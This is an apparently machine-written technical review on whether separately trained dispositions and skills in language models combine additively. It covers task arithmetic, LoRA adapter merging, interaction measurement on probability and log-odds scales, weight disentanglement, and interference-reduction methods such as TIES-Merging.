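# Whether separately trained dispositions combine predictably inside one model

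## What it means for trained dispositions to combine predictably

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are several billion adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict ordinary text, then adjust them so that the model answers questions as an assistant would. Much of this later adjustment shapes the model's manner and values. A developer may want a model to be warm, cautious, or ready to refuse dangerous requests. Each of these is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts.

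Developers usually want to train more than one disposition into a model. They may train a model for warmth and then for caution, or train a separate copy for each and combine the copies. Once they have tested the warm copy and the cautious copy, they would like to predict from those tests how the combined model will behave, because testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten dispositions, each present or absent, give 1,024 models. The combined model might show both changes in full, show a diluted version of each, or behave in a way that neither copy did. Experiments can show which of these happens, but only once it is clear what it means for two dispositions to "add".

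### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and training makes each successive token of those answers more probable. In preference training, people or another model mark the better of two whole answers, and training moves the model toward that answer and away from the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

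Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete method for training dispositions and applied it to 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. For each, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing its character. A larger "teacher" model answered a set of prompts with those statements in its instructions, and the smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without them. Preference training then taught the smaller model to favour the teacher's answers over its own. Finally, the smaller model wrote 12,000 reflections on itself and conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those.

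Whatever the method, the outcome is a new set of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference a name, the task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Here θ stands for the full list of weights, so τ is an equally long list recording how far each weight moved.

Many experiments on dispositions store the change in a more compact form, the LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The original weights stay frozen. Beside a weight matrix W, training fits two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

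ΔW = (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64 the two thin matrices have about 524,000 between them, some 3% as many. Maiya and colleagues used r = 64 and α = 128, so they doubled the product BA. Since B starts at zero, the adapter has no effect until training begins. Afterwards anyone can add ΔW into W for good, so an adapter is a task vector in compressed form. (From here on, A and B stand for two dispositions and not for these matrices.)

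### Merging, sequential training and joint training

Merging combines separately trained changes by arithmetic, with no further training:

θ(merged) = θ(start) + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = 1 this is the plain sum. With λ = ½ it is the average of the two fine-tuned models, which contains only half of each change. A tester who compares that average with the two full-strength models may well find a compromise between them, even if the two changes don't interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying values on held-out data. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but it means that a successful merge does not by itself show that full-strength changes add. To combine LoRA adapters, one has to add their products BA, because adding the thin matrices first and then multiplying creates cross terms that belong to neither adapter.

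Merging also needs a common starting model. The units inside a network have no fixed order, and reordering them, with matching changes to their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch may therefore store the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated features. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuning from one shared model largely preserves the correspondence between units. It also keeps the models' weights close together, and the loss in performance from averaging them has an upper limit that grows with the square of the distance between them.

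Sequential training means training a model for A and then for B. The final weights are θ(start) + τ_A + τ_B′, where τ_B′ is the change that training for B makes in a model that already has A. This change need not equal τ_B. After training for A, the model gives different answers, so the same B data push its weights in a different direction. Staged training is common. Lambert describes a recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, that uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts.

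In joint training, developers mix the data for all the dispositions and train once. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares this with separate training followed by merging, for five skills such as mathematics and coding. The paper counts distillation, in which one student model learns to imitate several specialist teachers, as a kind of merging. This can cause confusion, because distillation is further training and so is not merging in the arithmetical sense. Lambert reports that some recent models end their training with this kind of distillation, Kimi K3 with nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 with more than ten.

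### Adding in weights, in activations and in behaviour

A claim that two changes "add" can refer to the weights, to the activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it runs) or to the behaviour that a user sees. In a merge with λ = 1, the weights add by construction, so finding that they do would be trivial. Whether the activations or the behaviour also add is an open question.

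Take a toy network with two layers, which multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. Training for A adds U₁ and U₂ to these matrices, and training for B adds V₁ and V₂. If one multiplies everything out, the output of the merged network differs from the sum of the separate changes by

U₂V₁x + V₂U₁x

In the first term, A's change to the second layer acts on B's change to the first layer. In the other, B's change to the second layer acts on A's change to the first. So even in a network with no nonlinear steps, the effects of A and B on the output may not add when their weight changes add exactly. But each term is a product of two changes, so it is very small when both changes are small. Real networks have further terms of this kind because they have many layers with nonlinear functions between them.

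*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives a reason to expect that the extra terms are often small. It assumes that activations respond roughly linearly to adding task vectors, and derives from this that a model with two task vectors has activations close to the sum of those in two models with one each.

Dispositions that are independent in a model's activations may not be independent in its behaviour. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) examined steering, a method that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. It used directions for the five standard traits of personality psychology in two model families. Even after all geometric overlap between the directions was removed, pushing toward one trait still changed others. Steering is not training, so this is only indirect evidence about trained dispositions.

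### Measuring an interaction

The standard test needs four models: one with neither disposition, one with A only, one with B only and one with both. Score all four on the same test and call the scores Y₀, Y_A, Y_B and Y_AB. If the changes add, then Y_AB = Y_A + Y_B − Y₀, where the subtraction keeps the starting score from counting twice. The interaction is whatever remains:

I = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y₀

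The same number measures how much the effect of training for B changes when the model also has A. If I is zero, the two changes add up on that test. Interference is an interaction in which one change weakens or reverses the other.

What counts as "neither" matters because a training procedure can change a model even when it doesn't target a trait. *Persona Cartography*, a study of adapters for the five personality traits, found such effects with a control adapter made by the same procedure but without a target trait. Two merged adapters carry this side effect twice, while a jointly trained model carries it once, so the joint model can differ from the sum for reasons unrelated to either disposition.

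An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four models. If those errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of I is twice that of a single score. An experimenter who trains each of the four models only once cannot tell an interaction from random variation between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how repeated runs help, though it studies components of small language models, such as the choice of optimiser, rather than dispositions. Sengupta trained 16 combinations of five components, each with two random seeds, and measured prediction error in nats per token. Runs of the same configuration varied by about 0.0036 nats, about a sixth of the variation estimated from single runs, so several small interactions could be distinguished from noise.

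### A worked example on two scales

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of test prompts. The rate is 30% after training for A alone, 25% after training for B alone, and 60% after training for both. Training for A added 20 percentage points and training for B added 15, so the additive prediction is 45%. The interaction is the difference between the observed 60% and this prediction, or +15 points, which does not by itself show that the two trainings amplify each other.

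The odds, meaning the number of harmful answers for each harmless one, start at 1 to 9. Training for A raises them to 3 to 7, multiplying them by about 3.9, and training for B raises them to 1 to 3, multiplying them by 3. Applying both multipliers gives odds of 9 to 7, which means about 56% of answers are harmful. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the log-odds, so 56% is the additive prediction on the log-odds scale, and it removes most of the surprise in the combined result.

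| Model | Harmful answers | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| A only | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| B only | 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Both, if percentages add | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Both, if log-odds add | 56% | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Both, as measured | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |

With 200 independent test prompts for each model, the interaction of 15 points has a standard error of about 6, and most readers would take it seriously. On log-odds, the same 800 answers give an interaction of 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero.

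There is some reason to prefer log-odds to probabilities when testing whether effects add. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Changing the difference between two tokens' scores by a fixed amount changes their log-odds by a fixed amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, changed a model's apparent persona with example answers in the prompt and with steering at the same time. The two effects added in log-odds, but in probabilities they traced S-shaped curves, nearly flat at the ends and steep in the middle. However, neither change involved training, and the test answers were a single "yes" or "no". A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens before a judge labels it, and log-odds may not suit that label as well. Someone who has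 to deal with harmful answers will also care about how often they occur, which is a probability. A claim that dispositions add therefore has to specify whether they add in log-odds or in probabilities.

The choice between adding percentages and adding log-odds matters most near the ends of a scale. If the starting rate is 60% and each training alone raises it to 85%, adding percentages predicts 110%, which is impossible. A measured 95% would count as an interaction of −15 points, although adding log-odds predicts 96%. Ratings have ceilings too. In *Persona Cartography*, judges scored traits from −4 to 4, and the untrained model already scored 2 for openness. Two adapters that each raise openness by 1.5 points cannot together raise it by 3, whatever they do inside the model.

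Floors cause the opposite problem. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional character with two odd behaviours, then fine-tuned them to show one of the two and counted how often the other appeared. It appeared in 0% of answers from the starting model, after the documents alone and after the fine-tuning alone, but in between 23% and 93% after both. Measured in percentages, the entire effect is interaction. In log-odds, the interaction cannot be computed, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Zero in 100 answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the true rates had been 0.1% at the start and 3% after each step alone, adding log-odds would predict 49% after both. There is no evidence that the true rates were like this, but counts of zero cannot rule it out. A tester could learn more by reading the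 model's probabilities directly, or by choosing prompts on which the behaviour already occurs occasionally.

### Additive and predictable

A combined result is predictable if we can calculate it, within a stated error, from measurements of the separate changes using a rule fixed in advance. Additivity is the simplest such rule, but a result that isn't additive can still be easy to forecast. The S-shaped curves of Bigelow and colleagues are far from additive in probabilities, yet predictions from a formula with four fitted numbers had a 0.98 correlation with the model's behaviour on held-out data. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler case, again with prompts rather than training. Two cues about a user in one prompt shifted a model's response by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate shifts. The average shortfall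 was between 28% and 38% on all three models tested, so reducing the sum by a third would predict the averages well. Individual responses were less regular, and between 15% and 32% of them did not fall below the additive prediction.

Adding the separate effects can also give a wrong prediction for every pair of dispositions even when the average interaction is zero. This would happen if half of the pairs had an interaction of +15 points and the other half −15. A forecasting rule therefore has to be tested on individual combinations that were not used to fit it.

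Researchers' expectations about how separately trained dispositions combine fall into three broad views. The additive view, which draws on the task arithmetic of Ilharco and colleagues, is that the trained changes are largely independent and their effects sum. The interference view is that the changes conflict in the same weights and activations, so one training partly undoes another. The shared-character view is that narrow training shifts a single underlying character, as when training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, so two separate trainings both change that same character.

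## The case that separately trained changes add up

The additive view began with work on skills. Ilharco and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, a family of networks that match images to written labels. They fine-tuned separate copies on eight tasks, such as telling car models apart, reading handwritten digits and classifying satellite photographs. They could add and subtract the resulting task vectors with roughly the effects the arithmetic suggests, and they called this task arithmetic. Later theory gives some reason to expect the same of dispositions, and a precise condition for when two changes add.

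### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues divided a merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of a specialist, the copy fine-tuned on that task alone, to put tasks of different difficulty on one scale. When they added two task vectors, the merged model kept 98.9% of specialist accuracy on average over all pairs. The best model they made from all eight vectors kept 91.2%, while a single model trained jointly on the eight tasks reached 99.4%. Addition also worked on text, where merged pairs of six T5 language models, which other people had fine-tuned for jobs such as summarising news and answering questions, kept 96.7%.

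These percentages overstate how well the changes add. The largest CLIP model already averaged 64.8% before any fine-tuning, against 94.0% for the specialists, so a merged model that had learned nothing would still keep about 69% of the specialists' accuracy. Scaling coefficients (λ) of 0.3 to 0.5 were also often close to the best, so a typical successful sum contained each change at half strength or less. A classifier can tolerate this because its answer is correct as long as the right label scores highest, by any margin. A disposition such as warmth has no such threshold, so a partial effect leaves the model less warm than intended.

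In the experiment closest to testing a disposition, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on online comments with high toxicity scores. The fine-tuned model wrote toxic text in 57% of 1,000 samples, compared with 4.8% for the original. Subtracting the task vector from the original weights lowered the rate to 0.8%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. The effect was weaker in GPT-2 Small, where the rate fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%. Adding a task vector can thus strengthen a tendency and subtracting it can weaken that tendency, as one would expect if the model responds roughly linearly along that direction. But the experiment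 involved only one tendency, so it did not test whether two combine predictably.

Analogies are a harder test because they combine three vectors. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + τ_B − τ_A should work in place of τ_D. In one case, the researchers wanted to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative without using any labelled Amazon reviews. They added the task vector for classifying Yelp reviews to the vector from training on the plain text of Amazon reviews, then subtracted the vector from training on the plain text of Yelp reviews. With T5-base, this raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% reached with labelled Amazon data. Other gains were much smaller. With the largest T5 model, accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 95.0% to 95.1%.

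### Why addition works for skills

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds to the move linearly. Write θ₀ for the starting weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x. For a small change τ,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. If this held exactly, the effects of two task vectors on the output would always add. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the idea on the same eight image tasks. They applied the ordinary task vectors to the right-hand side of this formula in place of the real network. With the smallest of three CLIP models, the sum of the eight vectors then gave an average accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 71.4% in the real network. The real network must have been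 using nonlinear effects of the changes, so linearity alone cannot explain why the arithmetic works.

They proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement, under which each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task:

f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_A) if x belongs to task A
f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_B) if x belongs to task B
f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀) otherwise

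Given a picture of a car, the model with both vectors then produces the same output as the model with only the car vector, however nonlinear that output is in the weights. The paper measures departures from this ideal by adding a second task vector to a model that already has one and counting how many predictions change. Few changed when both vectors were weak, but many more did when both exceeded full strength.

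Pre-training appears to produce this property. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of the same design, the smallest model's specialists averaged 48.5%, but the sum of their task vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. This may be because a pre-trained network already handles cars and satellite photographs with largely separate parts, so training on one has little effect on the other. The researchers found some direct support for this when they broke a linearised model of satellite photographs into its component functions, which were much more active on satellite photographs than on cars. Theorists are still working on the details. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), for instance, analyses only a network's linear layers.

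Developers can also train for weight disentanglement. In linearised fine-tuning, they replace the network with its linear approximation from the start and fine-tune that, so the effects of different task vectors on the output add exactly. The sums of eight vectors then performed better:

| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Sum after ordinary fine-tuning | Sum after linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
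| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.5% |

Subtraction also improved. In the smallest model, removing a task lowered accuracy on it to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with a similar effect on a control task. However, developers have to run the linear approximation instead of the original network, which multiplies the computation by a constant factor. The advantage was also smallest in the largest model, which suggests the method may help less with today's language models.

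The table also shows the performance of ordinary addition more fairly than the normalised accuracies do. Ilharco and colleagues reported specialist averages of 90.2% for the smallest model and 94.0% for the largest. Measured against those averages, the ordinary sum retained about 55% of the improvement from fine-tuning in the smallest model and 70% in the largest. Language models may do about as well as the larger image models. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated the addition test with three T5 models, which kept 85% to 91% of specialist accuracy.

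Weight disentanglement is the wrong condition for dispositions, however, because its definition requires tasks whose inputs do not overlap. Image classification tasks can meet that requirement, since a picture of a car is never also a handwritten digit. But warmth and caution both apply to the same request for medical advice. Training for either should change the model's answer, and on the additive view the two changes will sum.

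Two changes can be perfectly additive and still spoil each other through off-target effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also applied linearised fine-tuning, which makes effects on the output add exactly by construction, to randomly initialised networks. The smallest model's specialists averaged 27.8%, but the model built from the sum of their task vectors scored 3.8%. Each task vector must have altered the output on the other tasks' inputs, and these alterations added up to a useless model. A tester could, however, have predicted the damage from the separate models. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) addresses this by adding a penalty to linearised fine-tuning that discourages each task vector from changing the model outside its own task.

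### Activations that add

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the network instead of at its output. They took two models fine-tuned from the same start, averaged their weights in various proportions, and compared the activations of the averaged model with the same average of the two models' activations. Cross-task linearity is a close match between the two:

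h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two fine-tuned models, and α lies between 0 and 1. This is more relevant to dispositions than weight disentanglement is, because it concerns how both changes affect the same input.

The researchers tested it on small image networks, some fine-tuned on digits rotated by different angles and others on different classes of photographs. In each of the last three layers, the averaged model's activations had almost the same direction and length as the average of the two models' activations. The match was not trivial, because the two models' own activations usually differed clearly. Ilharco and colleagues had found a similar match in outputs. When they averaged the weights of two specialist models, the resulting model's accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with the accuracy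 from running both specialists and averaging their outputs.

However, averaging two changes moves the weights only half as far as adding them, and the full sum lies outside the range between the two models that these tests covered. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove cross-task linearity, and linked it to the distance between the two models' weights and the flatness of the loss landscape around them. Both factors also appear in a more general calculation of when two changes add.

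### When the interaction vanishes

Let s(θ) be any smooth score of a model's behaviour, such as the log-odds of a refusal averaged over a set of prompts. Let g be the gradient of s at the starting weights. Let H be the matrix of its second derivatives, which records how the effect of changing one weight depends on every other weight. Expanding the score to second order gives

s(θ₀ + τ_A) ≈ s(θ₀) + gᵀτ_A + ½τ_AᵀHτ_A
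s(θ₀ + τ_B) ≈ s(θ₀) + gᵀτ_B + ½τ_BᵀHτ_B
s(θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ s(θ₀) + gᵀτ_A + gᵀτ_B + ½τ_AᵀHτ_A + ½τ_BᵀHτ_B + τ_AᵀHτ_B

In the interaction, everything cancels except one term:

I ≈ τ_AᵀHτ_B

The approximation leaves out terms of third order and higher. The exact interaction is the average of τ_AᵀHτ_B over all partial mixtures, where the strength of each change ranges from none to full and H is recomputed at each mixture. H is too large to write out for a model with billions of weights, but the four-model comparison measures the interaction without it.

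The terms that involve only one of the changes have dropped out, so the two changes can still add even if the score curves as A's strength increases and as B's strength increases. They also add when A's training raises a weight and B's training lowers it, which is the kind of conflict that the interference view stresses, as long as τ_AᵀHτ_B is zero.

Ilharco and colleagues observed that most of their task vectors were nearly orthogonal and speculated that this lets them add with little interference. They did not test whether pairs closer to orthogonal merge better. Song and Zheng nevertheless say that addition relies critically on task vectors occupying roughly orthogonal subspaces. Ordinary orthogonality is not enough, because it only makes τ_Aᵀτ_B zero, and additivity needs τ_AᵀHτ_B to be zero.

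Two changes to a model's weights can be at right angles and still interact. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the score is s = w₁w₂. Training for A sets w₁ to 1, and training for B sets w₂ to 1. These changes are at right angles and neither affects the score alone, but together they raise it from 0 to 1. If the score is instead s = w₁ + w₂, any two changes add, even identical ones. H depends on the score as well as the model, so the same two changes can add for one behaviour and interact for another. Near-right angles are also what chance would produce, since two random directions among 100 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0001.

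The formula explains why small changes add best. If both changes are half as large, their separate effects are halved too, but their interaction falls to a quarter. Suppose that each training alone raises a score by 20 points, and that both together raise it by 30 instead of 40. At half strength, the model would gain about 17.5 points instead of the predicted 20. Results from Ilharco and colleagues fit this. Their best values of λ were well below 1. High learning rates, which tend to move the weights further, hurt merged models more than single ones. A sum of eight vectors, which has 28 pairs that can interact, did worse than a sum of two.

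The same expansion shows that an averaging test is easy to pass. At the midpoint between two models, the mismatch is only one-eighth of (τ_A − τ_B)ᵀH(τ_A − τ_B), so two models could pass the test even if their changes interact noticeably when both are applied at full strength.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains the success and limits of task arithmetic by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. After a single step of gradient descent, a task vector is the negative gradient of that task's loss multiplied by the step size. Gradients of separate losses add, so the sum of two such vectors is exactly the step that joint training on both losses would take. With more steps, each model's gradients come from weights the other model never reached, so the sum only approximates joint training. This suggests that developers who plan to merge should train briefly. They may not lose much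 by doing so, since Ilharco and colleagues found in a test with two image tasks that the merged model stopped improving after the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

### Why traits may suit addition better than skills

A trait such as warmth calls for much the same adjustment on every input, unlike a skill such as reading traffic signs, which requires different answers for different inputs. If training for a trait only added a fixed shift to the model's activations on every prompt, merging two traits would mean adding their shifts.

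*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such pushes in Gemma 3 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. In the example closest to a disposition, the researchers fine-tuned the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios. The data never labelled either option as risky, but the fine-tuned model could afterwards identify itself as risk-taking or cautious. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. The researchers then trained one fixed vector in place of the adapter, and it worked at least as well as the adapter had.

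Adding the same vector on every prompt can still produce different behaviour on different prompts. Wang and colleagues also trained a fixed vector on data in which the model should take risks only when a trigger appeared. With the vector added on every prompt, the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind, with and without the trigger. The frozen network was apparently detecting the trigger by itself. A disposition to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones could work the same way, although this experiment did not test one.

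Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied the question on a much larger scale, with 18 language models of about 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their traits were answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic and in bullet points. For each trait, a model first answered 80 instructions with a description of the trait in its prompt. A rank-8 LoRA adapter then learned to reproduce those answers without the description. At each weight matrix, an adapter adds the vector ΔWz, where z is the matrix's current input. The researchers split this vector into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies:

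ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

μ is the average input, measured at the last token of a separate set of prompts. They ran each model with only one of the two parts and scored 1,000 new answers. They scored bullet points with a program that checked the format, and the other traits by word overlap with the prompted model's answers.

The constant part alone kept 88% of the gain on the traits, and the varying part alone kept 33%. These figures sum to more than 100%, so either part can replace the other to some extent. The contrast was sharper in a more direct check on French, which counted answers that a language identifier recognised as French. On that measure, the constant part alone kept 99% of the gain and the varying part kept 16%.

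The 88% figure depends on the measurement and training methods. The constant part kept only 55% when z was averaged over the whole prompt instead of taken at the last token, and 69% when full weight matrices were trained instead of LoRA adapters. Of the four traits, only the grumpy critic resembles what a developer would usually call a disposition, and neither caution nor honesty was tested.

Replacing an adapter with a constant vector and checking that the behaviour survives is a much stronger test than comparing the directions of the vectors it adds. Gröger and colleagues found that even an adapter with random weights pushes different prompts in fairly similar directions. Over nine behaviours, the average cosine between each prompt's push and the mean push was 0.66 for random adapters and 0.84 for trained ones. Some of the alignment that Wang and colleagues saw may have the same cause as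 the alignment in random adapters, but both groups also ran the replacement test.

The contrast between traits and skills is less simple than the argument suggests. On 17 tasks such as answering science questions and classifying news articles, the constant part kept 85% of the gain, almost as much as on the traits. Tasks differed from traits when the researchers removed the constant part, since the varying part alone still kept 61% of the gain on the tasks. The constant part did worst on arbitrary new content, keeping 64% of the gain for an invented table that assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet. So the important difference may be whether the model already has the behaviour or has to learn something new. A pre-trained model probably already has most of the dispositions that developers train for, since its training data includes a great deal of warm, cautious and grumpy text.

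Measurements during pre-training support this reading. Gröger and colleagues tried to make public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, LoRA adapters worked for at least 40 of the systems, while a single trained vector per layer worked for at most 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for nearly all of them. As with weight disentanglement, pre-training seems to make a simple change enough.

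If A's adapter adds the same vector whatever its input, B's change to an earlier layer cannot alter what A adds at a later one. This would remove one source of interaction. However, the researchers measured this constancy on ordinary prompts in a model without B, and B might move the activations outside the range they measured. The frozen layers above also respond nonlinearly to the combined change in activations, so the interaction still contains a second-derivative term, taken with respect to activations instead of weights.

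Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector on the same data with different random seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to each other. Two adapters for warmth might therefore perform equally well alone but interact differently with the same adapter for caution.

One measurement by Gröger and colleagues counts against the idea that traits simply add up. They trained a vector per layer for each trait, then gradually turned it toward other directions while keeping its length fixed. The trait lost half its gain at 44° when they turned the vector toward a random direction, but at only 26° when they turned it toward another trait's vector. At 26°, a vector keeps 90% of its strength in its original direction and gains 43% of its length in the other trait's direction. Weakening alone cannot explain the loss, because a vector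 that only shrinks must fall to about 70% of its length before half the gain disappears. The second trait must have caused most of the loss at less than half strength, and a plain sum would include it at full strength. But part of the loss may come from scoring by word overlap. A model that talks like a pirate in French shares few words with one that does so in English, so its score would drop even if both traits were fully present. Experiments that merge personality adapters can avoid this problem by rating each trait separately.

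## The case that separately trained changes interfere

On the interference view, separately trained changes can conflict because each is trained without examples of the other. When developers fine-tune a model for caution alone, the data contain no examples of warmth, so training does not penalise a weight change that increases caution but would make a warm model colder. Joint training would penalise that change because its data include examples of warmth. Many different sets of weights would make a model equally cautious, and training for caution alone does not favour the ones that would preserve warmth. On this view, the good results that Ilharco and colleagues got with pairs of image tasks are a favourable case, and merging should work less well as the changes become stronger, more numerous or more alike in the prompts they affect.

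Researchers who merge models use "interference" loosely, for almost any drop in performance compared with the specialist models, including off-target effects that one adapter would have had alone. Few merging experiments measure every adapter alone on every test, which means much of the evidence for interference could reflect either off-target effects or interactions between adapters.

### How one change can weaken another

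The most obvious conflict occurs when two changes push the same weight in opposite directions. If A's training raises a weight by 0.8 and B's training lowers it by 0.6, the sum raises it by only 0.2, and most of each change is lost. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each of the task vectors for eleven tasks. Opposite signs on the same weight appeared even when they combined just two models, and became more common as they added more. Two random vectors would also disagree in sign on about half their entries, so this result is weak evidence by itself. A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because reversing the signs of the largest entries at random steadily lowered performance, while reversing the signs of the smaller ones had little effect.

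Small changes can also interfere by diluting large ones when models are averaged. Yadav and colleagues found that a model with only the largest 20% of its changes performed about as well as one with all of them, so most of the small changes were redundant. If one of eight models raises a weight by 0.8 and the other seven barely move it, the averaged model raises it by about 0.1. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would avoid this dilution and keep the whole 0.8.

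Changes of unequal size are harder to combine. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mathematics adapter had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes) of 16.6, compared with 1.7 for code, 1.6 for medicine and 1.1 for general language tasks. If the four changes are roughly at right angles, the mathematics adapter makes up about 98% of the squared norm of their sum, so the merged model is close to one with the mathematics adapter alone.

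The plain sum of the four adapters lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. The mathematics adapter dominated the sum, but none of the four adapters improved GSM8K by itself. When the researchers searched for the best coefficient for each adapter, the best one for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, which partly subtracts it. Much of the loss may therefore be an off-target effect of the large mathematics adapter, with little conflict among the four.

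Each added adapter also moves the model further from its starting weights. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) expands the squared norm of the merged weights into separate terms. The part that comes from the adapters alone is

‖Σ αᵢΔWᵢ‖² = Σ αᵢ²‖ΔWᵢ‖² + Σ αᵢαⱼ⟨ΔWᵢ, ΔWⱼ⟩

where αᵢ is the coefficient of adapter i, the last sum runs over all i ≠ j, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Ten adapters of equal norm at right angles move the model about 3.2 times as far as one does. If each pair has a cosine of 0.2, the factor is about 5.3. Effects that are negligible for one adapter can become large at that distance. To bring the total back to the norm of a single adapter, a developer would have to scale all ten to 32% of their strength in the first case and 19% in the second.

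LoRA may make interference worse. According to *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025), LoRA adapters are harder to merge than fully fine-tuned models because each adapter can use only a few directions. This makes different tasks more likely to use the same dominant directions of the pre-trained model, and errors in early layers carry through to later ones.

### TIES-Merging and DARE

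Two 2023 methods for reducing interference shaped most later work. Yadav and colleagues designed the first, TIES-Merging, to deal with redundant changes and opposite signs. It first keeps the largest entries of each task vector, usually the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. Next, it chooses a sign for each weight by summing the remaining entries across task vectors and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the non-zero entries that have the chosen sign and adds the result, scaled by a coefficient λ, to the starting weights.

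For example, suppose that a model has four weights, that trimming keeps the two largest entries of each change, and that λ is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change B | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Plain sum | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | none | + | none |
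| TIES result | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

On the first weight, A's change of 0.8 is larger in magnitude than B's change of −0.6, so the merged model gets all of A's change and none of B's, even though this was the largest change B's training made. On the third weight, the two changes have the same sign, so the method averages them to 0.45, whereas adding them would give 0.9.

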